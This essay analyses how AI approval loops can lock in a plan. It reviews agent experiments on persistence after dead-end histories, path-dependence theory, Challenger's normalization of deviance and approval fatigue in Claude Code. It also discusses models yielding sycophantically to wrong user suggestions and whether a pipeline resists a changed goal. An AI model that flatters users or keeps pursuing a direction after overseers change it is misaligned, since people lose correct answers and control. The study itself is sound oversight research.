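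Their main experiment suggests that simple repetition is a real possibility. Players chose which of six potions to brew and tried to discover each recipe. People chose the same potion twice in a row 54 percent of the time. GPT-5.4, which played the game through a web page as a person would, did so 84 percent of the time. It also tended to repeat the same ingredients, whether or not they had worked, and got the recipe right in only 27 percent of rounds. A failed attempt used up only the turn, so there was no large investment to protect.

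GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort in this research, and newer models have since replaced all five models tested. The results are best read as evidence that models differ widely in persistence, from one that almost never changed its goal to one that changed it too often.

### Agents that start from a dead end

The experiment most relevant to an approval loop gave agents a record of earlier work. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and events, each with a question that required four linked documents to answer. In one collection, the question was which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. The route to the answer led from the event to a delegation, then to its leader, who had been the curator, and finally to Cobalt Laboratories. Other documents led through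 the organising committee to Meridian Analytics, a company unrelated to the answer.

Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu filled its history with ten searches along the dead-end route and the results the search tool would have returned. The agent could then make 12 search or read calls of its own. They counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive route.

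A long history might distract an agent whatever it contains, so the researchers also prepared a neutral history for every question. It had the same number of steps and results as the dead-end history and was within 5 percent of its length, but its documents mentioned neither route. The researchers tested each model on the same questions with no history, with the neutral history and with the dead-end history.

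With no history, every model switched to the productive strategy every time. The same was true with the neutral history, except for Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table shows how often each model switched strategy in the other two conditions.

| Model | After a neutral history | After a dead-end history | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
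| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 |

Eight of the nine models tested changed strategy less often after the dead-end history, all by a statistically significant amount. For seven of the eight, the effect was modest, and the agent still found the productive route at least 80% of the time. More capable models were not clearly less affected. Opus 5 had the largest drop of the four Claude models, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly larger drop than the smaller, faster Luna. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, could not be tested because its safety filter blocks fabricated tool histories.

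The difference between a modest and a large effect matters more when the decision repeats. If each new session had the same independent chance of staying on the dead end, Opus 5 would still be on it after three sessions about 0.3 percent of the time, and Qwen3-Next about 45 percent. Real sessions aren't independent, because an agent that gets stuck on a question once is likely to get stuck on it again, and because the record of failure keeps growing. But the calculation shows why Opus 5 might be acceptable as an evaluator in a planning system and Qwen3-Next might not.

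The measure could also miss some persistence. An agent that used most of its calls on the dead end and tried the productive route at the last moment counted as having changed strategy, just like one that left immediately.

### What in the history holds an agent back

An agent that ignored sunk costs should have been at least as willing to change course after the dead-end history as after the neutral one. The documents and the remaining budget were the same, and the ten unproductive steps were evidence that the route would not work. The agents were therefore wrong to switch less often after the dead-end history, but this doesn't show that they stayed because of the effort already spent.

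An alternative explanation is that some agents mistook the dead end for the answer. The question asked for an organisation, and the dead-end route finished at one, Meridian Analytics. The neutral history contained no such candidate. An agent that accepted Meridian Analytics as the answer would have had no reason to search further, even if it had reached the name in one step instead of ten.

Another possible explanation is that the agents were following instructions. After the ten steps, the user told the agent to continue its investigation "from where you left off". After a dead-end history, this is close to an instruction to stay on the dead end, whereas after a neutral history it doesn't favor any particular direction. An approval loop could easily have this problem, since the standard way to start a new session is to give the agent the notes and ask it to carry on.

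Xiao and Yu also tried histories of two and five dead-end steps. Qwen3-Next's rate of switching had already fallen a long way after two. If past effort were the main cause, the decline should build up with the number of steps. A large decline after only two fits better with an agent that simply follows its current lead. The other models showed small declines or none over the same range, which is too little to tell the explanations apart.

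### Whose work it was

An evaluator might continue plan A because the record attributes the earlier decisions to that evaluator (ownership), or because of the record's information about the plan, whoever wrote it (content). Ownership makes some difference in people, as the responsibility effect shows. If it also matters for models, a pipeline could reduce momentum by removing the evaluator's name from earlier approvals, but this would have no effect if only content matters.

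Xiao and Yu tested this by giving agents a written summary of the dead-end work, with one line for each step. They introduced half of the summaries as the work the agent had done so far and the rest as notes left by a previous assistant. Everything else about the work was the same. None of the ten models showed a statistically detectable difference in switching, and for eight of them Xiao and Yu could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in either direction.

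Qwen3-Next came closest to a statistically significant difference, but in the unexpected direction. It changed strategy 8 points less often when the work was a predecessor's than when it was its own. The result narrowly missed significance even before the correction for testing ten models, so it may be chance.

This is the best available evidence that ownership matters little to language models, but it is weaker than it looks. The reported confidence intervals imply that at least six of the ten models changed strategy in 98 percent or more of the trials under both descriptions. When a model almost always changes strategy, the label has almost no room to affect its choice. A harder test would use questions on which the agents often stay with the dead end, and would vary only who the work is attributed to.

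Opus 5 failed to change strategy in 15 percent of trials when given the full history of tool calls, but in almost none when given the short summary. The summary described the same searches but omitted most of the text that the tool had returned, and it was not part of the agent's own sequence of actions. Xiao and Yu did not set out to compare the two formats, so other differences between the experiments may be responsible. It is plausible, however, that a model is more inclined to continue a pattern when it sees its own actions than when it reads a report of them.

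Barkett and colleagues also varied who had made the original choice, and found that o4-mini gave slightly less to its own failing choice than to a predecessor's. In their persona study, the persona had championed the failing division, but the prompt also gave several other reasons to favour it, so the study doesn't contradict this result. Neither set of experiments has produced a human-like responsibility effect in a model.

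Xiao and Yu also ran a more natural version with no fabricated history. They rigged an agent's first five searches to favour the dead end, so the agent did the unproductive work itself, and then let the tool behave normally. Many agents stopped before making a sixth search. Most of those that continued changed strategy, with rates ranging from 49 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 99 percent for MiniMax M2.5. Opus 5 changed strategy 85 percent of the time, the same rate as after the fabricated history.

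This version had no neutral comparison, and the agents that kept searching may have been those already less confident in their results. For example, only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 trials reached a sixth search, and the model changed strategy in 24 of those. This 96 percent rate therefore can't be compared with the earlier 23.5 percent. The measure also leaves out agents that failed to change course because they stopped early with a wrong answer.

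### Failed steps left in the record

A record of failure can affect an agent's work even when it doesn't make the agent persist. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on simulated household tasks. They paused the agent partway through a task and inserted one to three failed actions into its history, each with the error message it would have produced. The failed actions changed nothing in the simulated house, and the agent had as many moves left as before. For comparison, other copies of the agent received the same number of harmless steps with the same amount of text.

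Adding three failed actions to an agent's history lowered its success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, and adding three harmless steps lowered it by a little under 6, so most of the drop in this case came from the extra text. Across all comparisons, failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than harmless ones. Deleting a single real failure from the history raised success by 2 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 14 to 20 points on a different set of tasks. Deletion also shortens the history.

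The design resembles the test for unjustified momentum, because the state of the world stays the same and only the history changes. However, Wang and colleagues measured whether the agent completed its task, which doesn't directly show whether it stayed with an earlier plan. They show one agent that repeated an invalid action in a loop, but they don't report how often this happened.

The results suggest that keeping every error message in the record, so that evaluators notice the failures of plan A, could lower the quality of a small model's work without making a change of plan any more likely. Deleting the messages would also have a drawback, because an evaluator can't learn from failures that the record no longer contains.

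### First guesses and suggestions from the user

An evaluator could also favour plan A because it thought of that plan first. Xiao and Yu asked some agents to state a first guess before searching, then compared their answers with those of agents that hadn't guessed. If models became attached to their guesses, accuracy should have fallen. It didn't fall detectably in any of the nine models they could analyse, and GLM-5's accuracy rose by 9.5 points. But the questions were about invented people, so the agents had no information on which to base a guess and little reason to defend one, whereas an approved plan usually has arguments to support it.

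Suggestions from the user had a much larger effect. In another condition, the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models, while Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 resisted the suggestion. Sycophancy and attachment to the first idea could explain this result equally well. In an approval loop, a message that the manager believes in plan A might therefore matter more than any number of the model's own earlier approvals.

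The models also went wrong at different stages. People responsible for a failing decision seem to search for evidence fairly but judge it unfairly, as the experiments at Göttingen showed. GPT-5.6 Luna went wrong in the search. When the user suggested a wrong name, 79 percent of its searches included that name, and the share of trials in which it found contrary evidence fell from 76 to about 20 percent. MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary documents in most trials, but in 45 percent of those trials it still appeared to adopt the wrong answer.

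Telling Luna to look for evidence against the leading idea raised its accuracy by 30 points. The same instruction led MiniMax to open more contrary documents but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory, but the results are a reason not to assume that one instruction will help every evaluator.

Nine of the ten models also adopted the wrong answer more often when the search results listed the document supporting it before the one supporting the right answer than when the order was reversed. The differences ranged from about 8 to 66 points. The effect almost disappeared when the models received all the evidence in full and did not have to search for it. This is anchoring, not momentum, but it would become momentum if a loop always listed the incumbent plan first.

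Two other tendencies could help an incumbent plan, although none of these experiments tested for them. A planner that settled for its first attempt would give the evaluator no serious alternative to plan A. And if the model judging plan A had also written it, it might prefer its own output and reject a better plan from a person. That preference would have favoured plan A just as much when it was a new proposal, so it isn't momentum.

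### How far these tasks are from approving plans

None of these experiments had a model approve a plan, see the results and then judge the plan again over many cycles. Xiao and Yu's agents come closest, but they were searching for an existing fact, and their work on the dead end brought neither route closer to completion. In a code migration, earlier work on plan A does reduce the work that remains, so an evaluator has to separate a good reason to continue from a bad one. An agent that recognises a useless search might still find that difficult.

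The agents also chose their own next steps, whereas an evaluator judges proposals that other components have written. An evaluator could be less persistent because it has no sequence of its own actions to extend, or more persistent if every proposal it sees is a version of plan A. Of the studies here, only Barkett and colleagues' adviser study had a model judge somebody else's plan, and its results are too inconsistent to show whether evaluators are more or less persistent than agents.

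The largest gap in these experiments is that most of the agents worked through a single session, with a history the researchers had fixed in advance. In a loop, the evaluator's report on one cycle becomes part of the record for the next. A small bias could then grow, because each approval adds another favourable report, or fade, because each failure adds contrary evidence. A single session can't show which would happen, just as Staw's one-round experiment couldn't show whether people would eventually withdraw.

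Longer simulations exist, but they measure other things. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), eleven models ran the finances of a simulated company for up to 132 months. Each month, the model could update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Only 16 percent of the companies survived to the end, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. A company could fail because the model raised money too late or misread the accounts, with no failing project to abandon. Poor decisions over many cycles therefore aren't enough to demonstrate escalation, since a model can manage a long task badly without favouring its earlier choices.

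## How an approval loop can lock in a direction without a biased evaluator

The experiments so far looked for bias in the evaluator. But even an unbiased evaluator may approve the same direction cycle after cycle, because each approval changes what the next cycle starts with, including which tools exist, what the company knows, which proposals the planners write and what everyone regards as acceptable. A direction can gain enough from these changes to keep getting approved even when the company would have done better with another.

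### What path dependence and lock-in mean

A process is path dependent if each step makes its own repetition more likely, so that early events affect later outcomes. Lock-in occurs when a better alternative exists but the process no longer moves to it. Path dependence doesn't always end in lock-in, because a company might settle on plan A through an accident of timing and plan A might still be the best plan.

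Many writers use "path dependence" more loosely, to mean only that history matters. Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that history can affect what happens next without affecting what happens in the long run. One of his examples is early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Knowing who held a seat last would have helped predict who would hold it next, but over time each man held it about equally often.

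According to the Ergodic Theorem, the long-run behavior of a process does not depend on its starting point if the process has a finite number of possible states, can get from any state to any other, and moves between them with probabilities that never change. Suppose a pipeline uses either design A or design B. In each cycle, it has a 2 percent chance of switching to B when it is using A, and a 0.5 percent chance of switching to A when it is using B. In the long run, it will spend 20 percent of its cycles on A, wherever it began. However, a pipeline that begins on A will stay there for 50 cycles on average, which may be longer than the project lasts.

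Lock-in can be permanent only if at least one of the theorem's conditions fails. In an approval loop, the obvious candidate is the condition that the probability of leaving A stays fixed, since that probability may drop each time the company uses A again.

### From an urn to a single winner

The standard illustration of self-reinforcement is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

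If the first ball is red, the urn then contains two red balls and one blue, so the share of red is two thirds. The next draw raises that share to three quarters if it is red, which has a probability of 2/3, and lowers it to one half if it is blue. The expected share after the next draw is therefore

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

The same holds at every later draw, so the expected long-run share of red remains two thirds. If the first ball had been blue, the expected share of red would have been one third. The actual share could settle anywhere between zero and one, because the early draws are random and later ones have less and less influence. After a first red draw, red has a 75 percent chance of ending with the larger share.

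An approval loop can lock in a direction even when its evaluator is fair. Suppose designs A and B are equally good and each starts with one proposal. The planning models study the record and write proposals for each design in proportion to its past approvals, counting the initial proposal as one approval. The evaluator picks the best proposal, which is equally likely to be any of them, so A's chance of winning equals its share of the proposals. The evaluator gives no proposal extra credit for its history, so a test of the evaluator alone would find no momentum, but the loop as a whole still favours whichever design won first.

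The urn does not produce lock-in, though, because both colours keep appearing. Page also notes that the next draw depends only on how many balls of each colour came before, not on their order. In real projects, the order often matters. An approval in the first cycle may fix a data format that every later plan must use, while the same approval in the tenth cycle might affect only one module.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes how one of two competing technologies can take the whole market. The model has two types of buyer, who prefer different technologies and arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

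The same model fits a migration in which half of the modules suit design A and half suit design B. The better-suited design starts out worth 3 units more, and each past use of a design adds 1 unit to its value. The evaluator always chooses the design that is worth more for each module. At first, every module gets the design that suits it. But if A happens to get 4 uses ahead, it is worth more even for modules that suit B. From then on, the evaluator chooses A every time, and A's lead grows.

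One of the two designs reaches this point after 16 cycles on average. They start with equal chances, but if the first module suits A, A's chance of winning rises to 62.5 percent. In the urn, a first red draw gives red an expected share of two thirds, whereas here the winning design's share eventually approaches 100 percent.

Each choice in this process is right for its module, but the result can still be poor. Suppose each use of B adds 2 units, while each use of A adds 1. If the first four modules all suit A, which happens one time in 16, the evaluator will choose A forever. If the company had instead used B for the next eight cycles, B would have become the better design for every module.

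Small incentives also stop working. When A is 4 uses ahead in the original example, a bonus of 2 units would persuade the evaluator to choose B for a module that suits it. Ten cycles later, the bonus would have to be more than 11.

Arthur found the opposite when each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites. The technologies then share the market about equally, and early accidents have no lasting effect. Two technologies may also share the market if both improve with use but the improvements eventually run out. A migration tool might improve quickly over the first few dozen modules and hardly at all afterwards, so a design's early lead wouldn't necessarily keep growing.

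### Four ways an approval can make its own repetition easier

Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, extended these ideas from markets to single organisations. Their theory has three phases. In the preformation phase, an organisation has many options, although its habits and culture already influence its choice. A decision then sets off, often unintentionally, a self-reinforcing process that narrows the options during the formation phase. In the lock-in phase, one pattern dominates and even newcomers adopt it. Some variation remains, which they compare to movement within a corridor. A pipeline locked into design A might still leave open which module to convert next.

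Sydow and colleagues distinguish path dependence from escalation of commitment, in which a course of action fails from the start. A path-dependent course usually succeeds for a while and becomes a problem only when circumstances change or a better option appears. An evaluator looking for signs of failure might therefore find a long record of success and no reason to consider alternatives.

The best known of the theory's four mechanisms is coordination, where a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. In a planning pipeline, the coding agents, test scripts and monitors may all expect the formats of design A. A plan that uses B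 would need its own tools, or a conversion step wherever the two designs meet.

Two things are complementary when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a payment module is worth 3 units and a reporting module 2, but together they are worth 7 if they use the same design. Once the payment module uses design A, a reporting module built on A adds 4 units, while one built on design B adds only 2. The evaluator should count this difference, and each further module built on A may add to A's advantage. This effect is broader than the falling cost of completing a single project, because it also favours A for work that nobody has planned yet.

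*On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) discusses a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organisation with extremely long working hours. Its recruitment, project prices and meeting times had gradually adapted to those hours, so it could not easily have shortened the hours without changing the rest.

Learning makes a repeated activity faster, cheaper and more reliable. It also gives the evaluator better data about the incumbent plan, A, than about an untried alternative, B. Suppose the budget is 10 units, and the evaluator requires 90 percent confidence that a plan will stay within it. Experience with A has produced a cost estimate of 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate for B is 7, with a standard deviation of 3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, A is almost certain to stay within budget, and B has about an 84 percent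 chance of doing so. The evaluator therefore rejects B, although it is probably cheaper. Because nobody uses B, its estimate never improves, and the evaluator may reject it for the same reason in every later cycle.

The remaining mechanism is that people often adopt a practice because they expect others to adopt it and want to be on the winning side. In an approval loop, human proposers learn what gets approved, and planning models can too if their prompts or training data contain approved proposals.

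If planners copy designs in proportion to their past approvals, the process is a Pólya urn. If they favor the majority more strongly than that, the loop can lock in one design. Suppose each design's share of new proposals is proportional to the square of its past approvals. When design A leads by two to one, it gets four fifths of the proposals instead of two thirds. Eventually, one design will win every cycle from then on. A fair evaluator can't prevent this, because it can only choose among the proposals it receives.

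Giving a manager the authority to overrule the pipeline may not prevent lock-in. Sydow and colleagues report a computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau in which formal authority held back the self-reinforcing process at first, but its influence faded and lock-in followed. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it doesn't show that managers in general will fail. It does suggest that the best time to intervene is before a direction has gathered much support.

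Some critics complained that the theory leaves no room for human choice. Sydow and colleagues reply that people make the initial decision and must keep acting in the same way for the pattern to survive, but that their room to act differently shrinks. Critics also described the theory as linear, with each event leading predictably to the next. Sydow and colleagues answer that nobody can tell at the start which small event will matter. They also stress that lock-in is the exception, and that most decisions never trigger a self-reinforcing process.

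### Whether lock-in is a mistake anyone could have avoided

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices have lasting effects but doubt that this often leads to avoidable errors. They divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, the early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this when it was made. Only the third involves an avoidable error, because a better outcome was feasible and someone knew enough to achieve it.

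Liebowitz and Margolis argue that avoidable errors are rare because people can profit by preventing them. In one of Arthur's later examples, the first user gains 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B becomes more valuable once enough people have adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis treat A and B as two building sites competing for 100 firms. The owner of site B could spend up to 2,090 on attracting firms and the owner of site A only 1,450, so the owner of B should be able to pay the early arrivals enough to choose the better site.

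A company that runs an approval loop is in an even better position than the landowner, since it bears the early costs of both designs and receives all the later benefits. But somebody has to compare whole sequences of cycles, and an evaluator that judges only the next plan doesn't. The company also has to know that B is promising, which it may never learn if it never tries B.

Liebowitz and Margolis would not normally count an error due to ignorance as avoidable, but they make an exception for a model by Robin Cowan, in which each trial of a technology reveals more about its merits. A central planner in that model could gain from experiments that independent users wouldn't pay for, so Liebowitz and Margolis classify the lock-in as avoidable in principle. A company is a central planner for its own projects. If a trial of B costs 1 unit and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a saving of 10,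 failing to run it is a mistake, even though nobody yet knows whether B is better.

The historical evidence for harmful lock-in is also disputed. Sydow and colleagues describe Sony's Betamax videotape format as technologically superior to VHS, and attribute the victory of VHS to an agreement with Hollywood studios. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the formats were technically similar, but VHS tapes could record for longer. Sony started selling Betamax in 1975, two years before RCA brought VHS to American shops, yet VHS was outselling it within months. Their account is much more detailed, and if it is right, the early leader lost to a product that buyers preferred.

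Durand and Vergne (2010), in *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, recommend relying less on historical cases and more on simulations, experiments and the study of counterfactuals. A case study can show that VHS won, but not whether it would still have won after a different first move. Todea (2026), in *Organizational Path Dependence in the Light of Practices*, adds that research on organisations often overlooks the self-reinforcing mechanisms themselves. Both criticisms are fair, but AI pipelines are much easier to study than markets, because a company can copy a pipeline, change the first approval and see whether the copies still produce the same design.

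### When an approval changes the standard

In all of these examples, the evaluator applies the same standard each time. Precedent works differently, because an earlier approval becomes a reason to approve something similar. Page discusses the legal doctrine of *stare decisis*, which gives weight to past rulings but still allows courts to overturn them.

Following precedent is useful because it treats similar proposals alike and lets other teams predict what the evaluator will accept. Some philosophers also value consistency with past judgments as a mark of group agency. The danger is that a series of small exceptions can move a standard a long way.

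Suppose a company requires that no more than 2 percent of tests fail after each stage of a migration. The evaluator makes an exception for a stage that slightly exceeds the limit, and the next evaluator compares its stage with that exception. If each stage's failure rate can be a tenth higher than the last one approved, the permitted rate reaches 5.2 percent after ten stages. No evaluator has approved a large change, though one who saw the final figure beside the original standard might have rejected it.

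The best-known case of a shifting standard is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, were supposed to seal the joint. At flight readiness reviews before every launch, the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, and then successive levels of NASA management had to certify that the hardware was ready and account for problems seen on earlier flights.

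The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, traced the problem to the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers examining the boosters afterwards found that gas had eroded one of the primary O-rings by about 0.05 inches. The design had not allowed for any erosion. When more erosion appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.09 inches, and a laboratory test indicated that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA approved further flights because of that small margin.

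In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past two primary O-rings. Reviewers noted before the next flight that the same thing could happen again and judged it acceptable. That April, gas eroded a primary O-ring in a different booster joint by 0.171 inches and reached the secondary O-ring behind it. NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches but waived it for each later flight, including Challenger's last.

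The night before that launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, the lowest at which the joints had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's management withdrew the recommendation. The commission later compared all the previous flights and found damage on all four with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Reviewers had the records needed for this comparison, but they habitually asked whether each new problem fell within past experience, which made the link to temperature easy to miss.

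The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted increasing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Past success was only weak evidence of safety. If a shuttle had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every flight, 24 flights in a row would succeed about 38 percent of the time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had followed the review procedure and, at each step, reclassified an unexpected problem as an acceptable risk. She called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers had not knowingly broken the rules to meet the schedule, but pressure to keep launching and the division of information among groups contributed along with precedent. Like the Shoreham power plant, Challenger is an extreme case, so it can't show how often a relaxed standard does no harm.

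Sunk costs explain little of this history. The reviewers weren't mainly trying to recover money spent on the O-rings, and each flight was a new risk. An AI evaluator with no sunk-cost bias could make the same mistake if its record showed earlier approvals of a similar fault but omitted the original standard and the reason for the exception.

### Approval by habit

Reviewers can also approve too much because they stop looking closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. By default, Claude Code needed the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users who had to keep clicking "approve" paid less attention over time.

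According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of these requests. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites 93 percent. The figures may cover different periods or users, so the difference doesn't show that scrutiny has declined. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either. Anthropic says most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 percent of all requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent. To measure attention, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests users approve.

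Changes in the same users' behaviour are more informative. Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the tool approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share passes 40 percent by the 750th session. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which interprets the gradual rise as a "steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may be changing the default settings to suit themselves.

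Experienced users still supervise the tool, however. Blockchain News reports that new users interrupt it in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users seem to check fewer actions in advance and step in more often during the work. That may be a better use of their attention, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they catch the errors that matter. These figures also concern individual actions, and a manager may read a plan for the next month's work far more carefully than a request to run a test.

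Habituation, the weakening of a response through repetition, creates momentum only when it favors the incumbent plan over its alternatives. Suppose a manager would reject 20 percent of the proposals they read properly, and approves everything they only skim. If they read 90 percent of proposals at first and 30 percent later, their approval rate rises from 82 to 94 percent. If they skim all plans equally often, the incumbent gains no advantage. But the incumbent is usually the familiar plan. If the manager reads every unfamiliar plan and only 30 percent of familiar ones, a plan has an 80 percent chance of approval when it is new and a 94 percent chance once it is familiar. Its momentum is 14 percentage points, all of it unjustified if nothing else about the plan has changed.

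Precedent and habituation can produce the same approval rate for different reasons. A habituated manager may overlook a fault but reject the plan once someone points it out. A manager who follows precedent sees the fault and approves the plan because an earlier one had the same fault. The Challenger reviews mostly followed precedent, since engineers inspected the O-rings after flights and discussed the damage in detail.

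An AI evaluator in a fresh session should be less prone to habituation than a person who has just read hundreds of similar proposals. But it may be at least as influenced by precedent, because the record it reads can include the earlier approvals.

### How small advantages compound

A small advantage compounds over repeated cycles, whatever its source. If momentum raises a plan's chance of renewal from 70 to 78 percent per cycle, its chance of surviving ten cycles rises from 2.8 to 8.3 percent.

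This bias would change the evaluator's decision in only 8 of every 100 reviews, so a company that checked a few dozen decisions might easily miss it. But among 1,000 such plans, about 83 would survive ten cycles instead of 28.

Long survival doesn't prove momentum, because differences in plan quality can also produce it. Suppose half of all plans are good and have a 90 percent chance of renewal each cycle, while the rest are poor and have a 50 percent chance. The average chance in the first cycle is again 70 percent, but 17.5 percent of plans survive ten cycles without any momentum. The renewal rate among surviving plans also rises, from 70 percent in the first cycle to about 90 percent in the tenth. It rises only because the evaluator has already rejected most of the poor plans, though it could look like growing attachment to old ones.

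The self-reinforcing mechanisms can raise an individual plan's chance of renewal each time it is renewed. Suppose the chance starts at 70 percent and rises by 2 percentage points with every renewal, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The plan then has a 9.2 percent chance of surviving ten cycles, slightly more than the 8.3 percent it would have if its chance of renewal were a constant 78 percent. Once it has survived those ten cycles, it has a 73 percent chance of never being rejected, whereas at the constant rate it would have only an 8.3 percent chance of surviving ten more.

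## Whether momentum gives the whole pipeline a purpose

A plan that becomes harder to reject with each renewal can look like a goal of the pipeline itself. A manager might say so if the company changed its mind and the work continued anyway. If the manager were right, the open agency model would lose one of its main attractions, which is that its components have no lasting goals to defend.

The argument from momentum to purpose has five steps:

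1. Approved plans change the world and the written record.
2. Evaluators respond to both when they judge the next plan.
3. Directions that earlier cycles approved therefore tend to persist.
4. A direction that persists when the people in charge want something else works like a goal.
5. The pipeline therefore has a goal that nobody gave to any of its components.

We can accept the first step, since a planning cycle does leave behind things like a half-converted program and a folder of design documents. Evaluators respond to this earlier work, but not always by favouring the existing plan. Most of the models that Xiao and Yu tested changed course less often after a record of unproductive work, but the students in McCain's study, who saw every bad result, eventually withdrew.

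Whether directions persist depends on which response is stronger, and on whether leaving a direction gets harder each time the company renews it. None of the experiments with language models ran an approval loop long enough to show whether that happens.

The inference from persistence to a goal is much weaker, since plenty of things persist without having a goal. In most of the known cases, the people in charge also still wanted the thing that persisted. The Long Island Lighting Company wanted its nuclear plant, and NASA wanted to keep launching shuttles. These cases therefore don't show that a direction can outlast the people who chose it.

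### A blocked route and a changed goal

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes William James's comparison of Romeo with iron filings. Filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, whereas Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed goal.

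This contrast suggests a blocked-route test, which checks whether the system finds another route to the same end when something blocks the usual one. A changed-goal test is also necessary, because a system can pursue a goal without being attached to it. This second test checks whether the system works to restore the old goal after the people in charge change it.

Both tests can give results that are a matter of degree. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) treats goal-directedness this way, with at least two partly independent components.

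A boulder rolling downhill is hard to stop only because it is heavy and moving. It may bounce off a rock and carry on, but it will stop in the first deep hollow, even if the valley floor is just beyond. If workers dig a channel that leads somewhere else, the boulder will follow it.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window, so it passes a mild version of the blocked-route test, though it can't switch to an electric heater if the boiler breaks. When someone turns the dial to 17, it lets the room cool and does nothing to restore the old setting. It has a simple goal that anyone can replace. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the related point that a living thing or machine can correct for disturbances and return to its earlier state without anticipating anything.

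Suppose parliament cuts the budget of a ministry's training programme. Officials may pay for the programme from another fund or move it to a friendly agency. If a new minister decides to close it, the officials may commission a study of its benefits, warn local politicians about job losses, and later revive it under a different name. This ministry passes both tests. But its officials' careers depend on the programme, and many officials believe in it, so the ministry's purpose may just be their individual purposes combined.

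### The tests applied to the migration

In the two-plan example, once the company had spent 6 units on plan A, A's net value was 5 units and plan B's was 4. Suppose the tool that converts modules to design A then stops working. The planning models propose converting the rest by hand, which would cost 6 units instead of 4 and reduce A's net value to 3. An unbiased evaluator would switch to B, but the biased evaluator adds 0.3 for each unit already spent, scores A at 4.8, and approves the hand conversion.

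The pipeline now has another route to design A, although no component was trying to save A. The planning models offered varied options, as they always do, and the evaluator's bias led it to pick the one that ended in A. Together they had the same effect as a deliberate search for a way to reach A. This happens only if the bias favours a result rather than a procedure. A manager who approves plans because the procedure looks familiar would have lost that reason when the tool broke.

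The blockage has to be bad enough to make B the better choice. If converting by hand reduced A's value by only 4.5 units, A would have a net value of 4.5 and an unbiased evaluator would continue it too.

It is also somewhat unclear which goal the pipeline is pursuing, because "move the program to design A" and "move the program off the old system" predict the same behaviour as long as the work goes smoothly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses how hard it is to tell a goal from a more narrowly specified one. It concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Even so, a company that blocks the route to A will learn which description better predicts its pipeline's behaviour, which is useful to know before the goal changes.

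For the changed-goal test, suppose the company merges with a customer that uses design B and tells the pipeline to move everything to B. Some proposals for A will probably keep appearing. If the planning models copy designs in proportion to their past approvals, and A has 9 approvals to B's 1, 90 percent of the first proposals will still be for A. The change is slow, but no part of the pipeline resists it. If the evaluator follows the new instruction and approves only B, A's share falls to 50 percent after eight cycles and 25 percent after 26.

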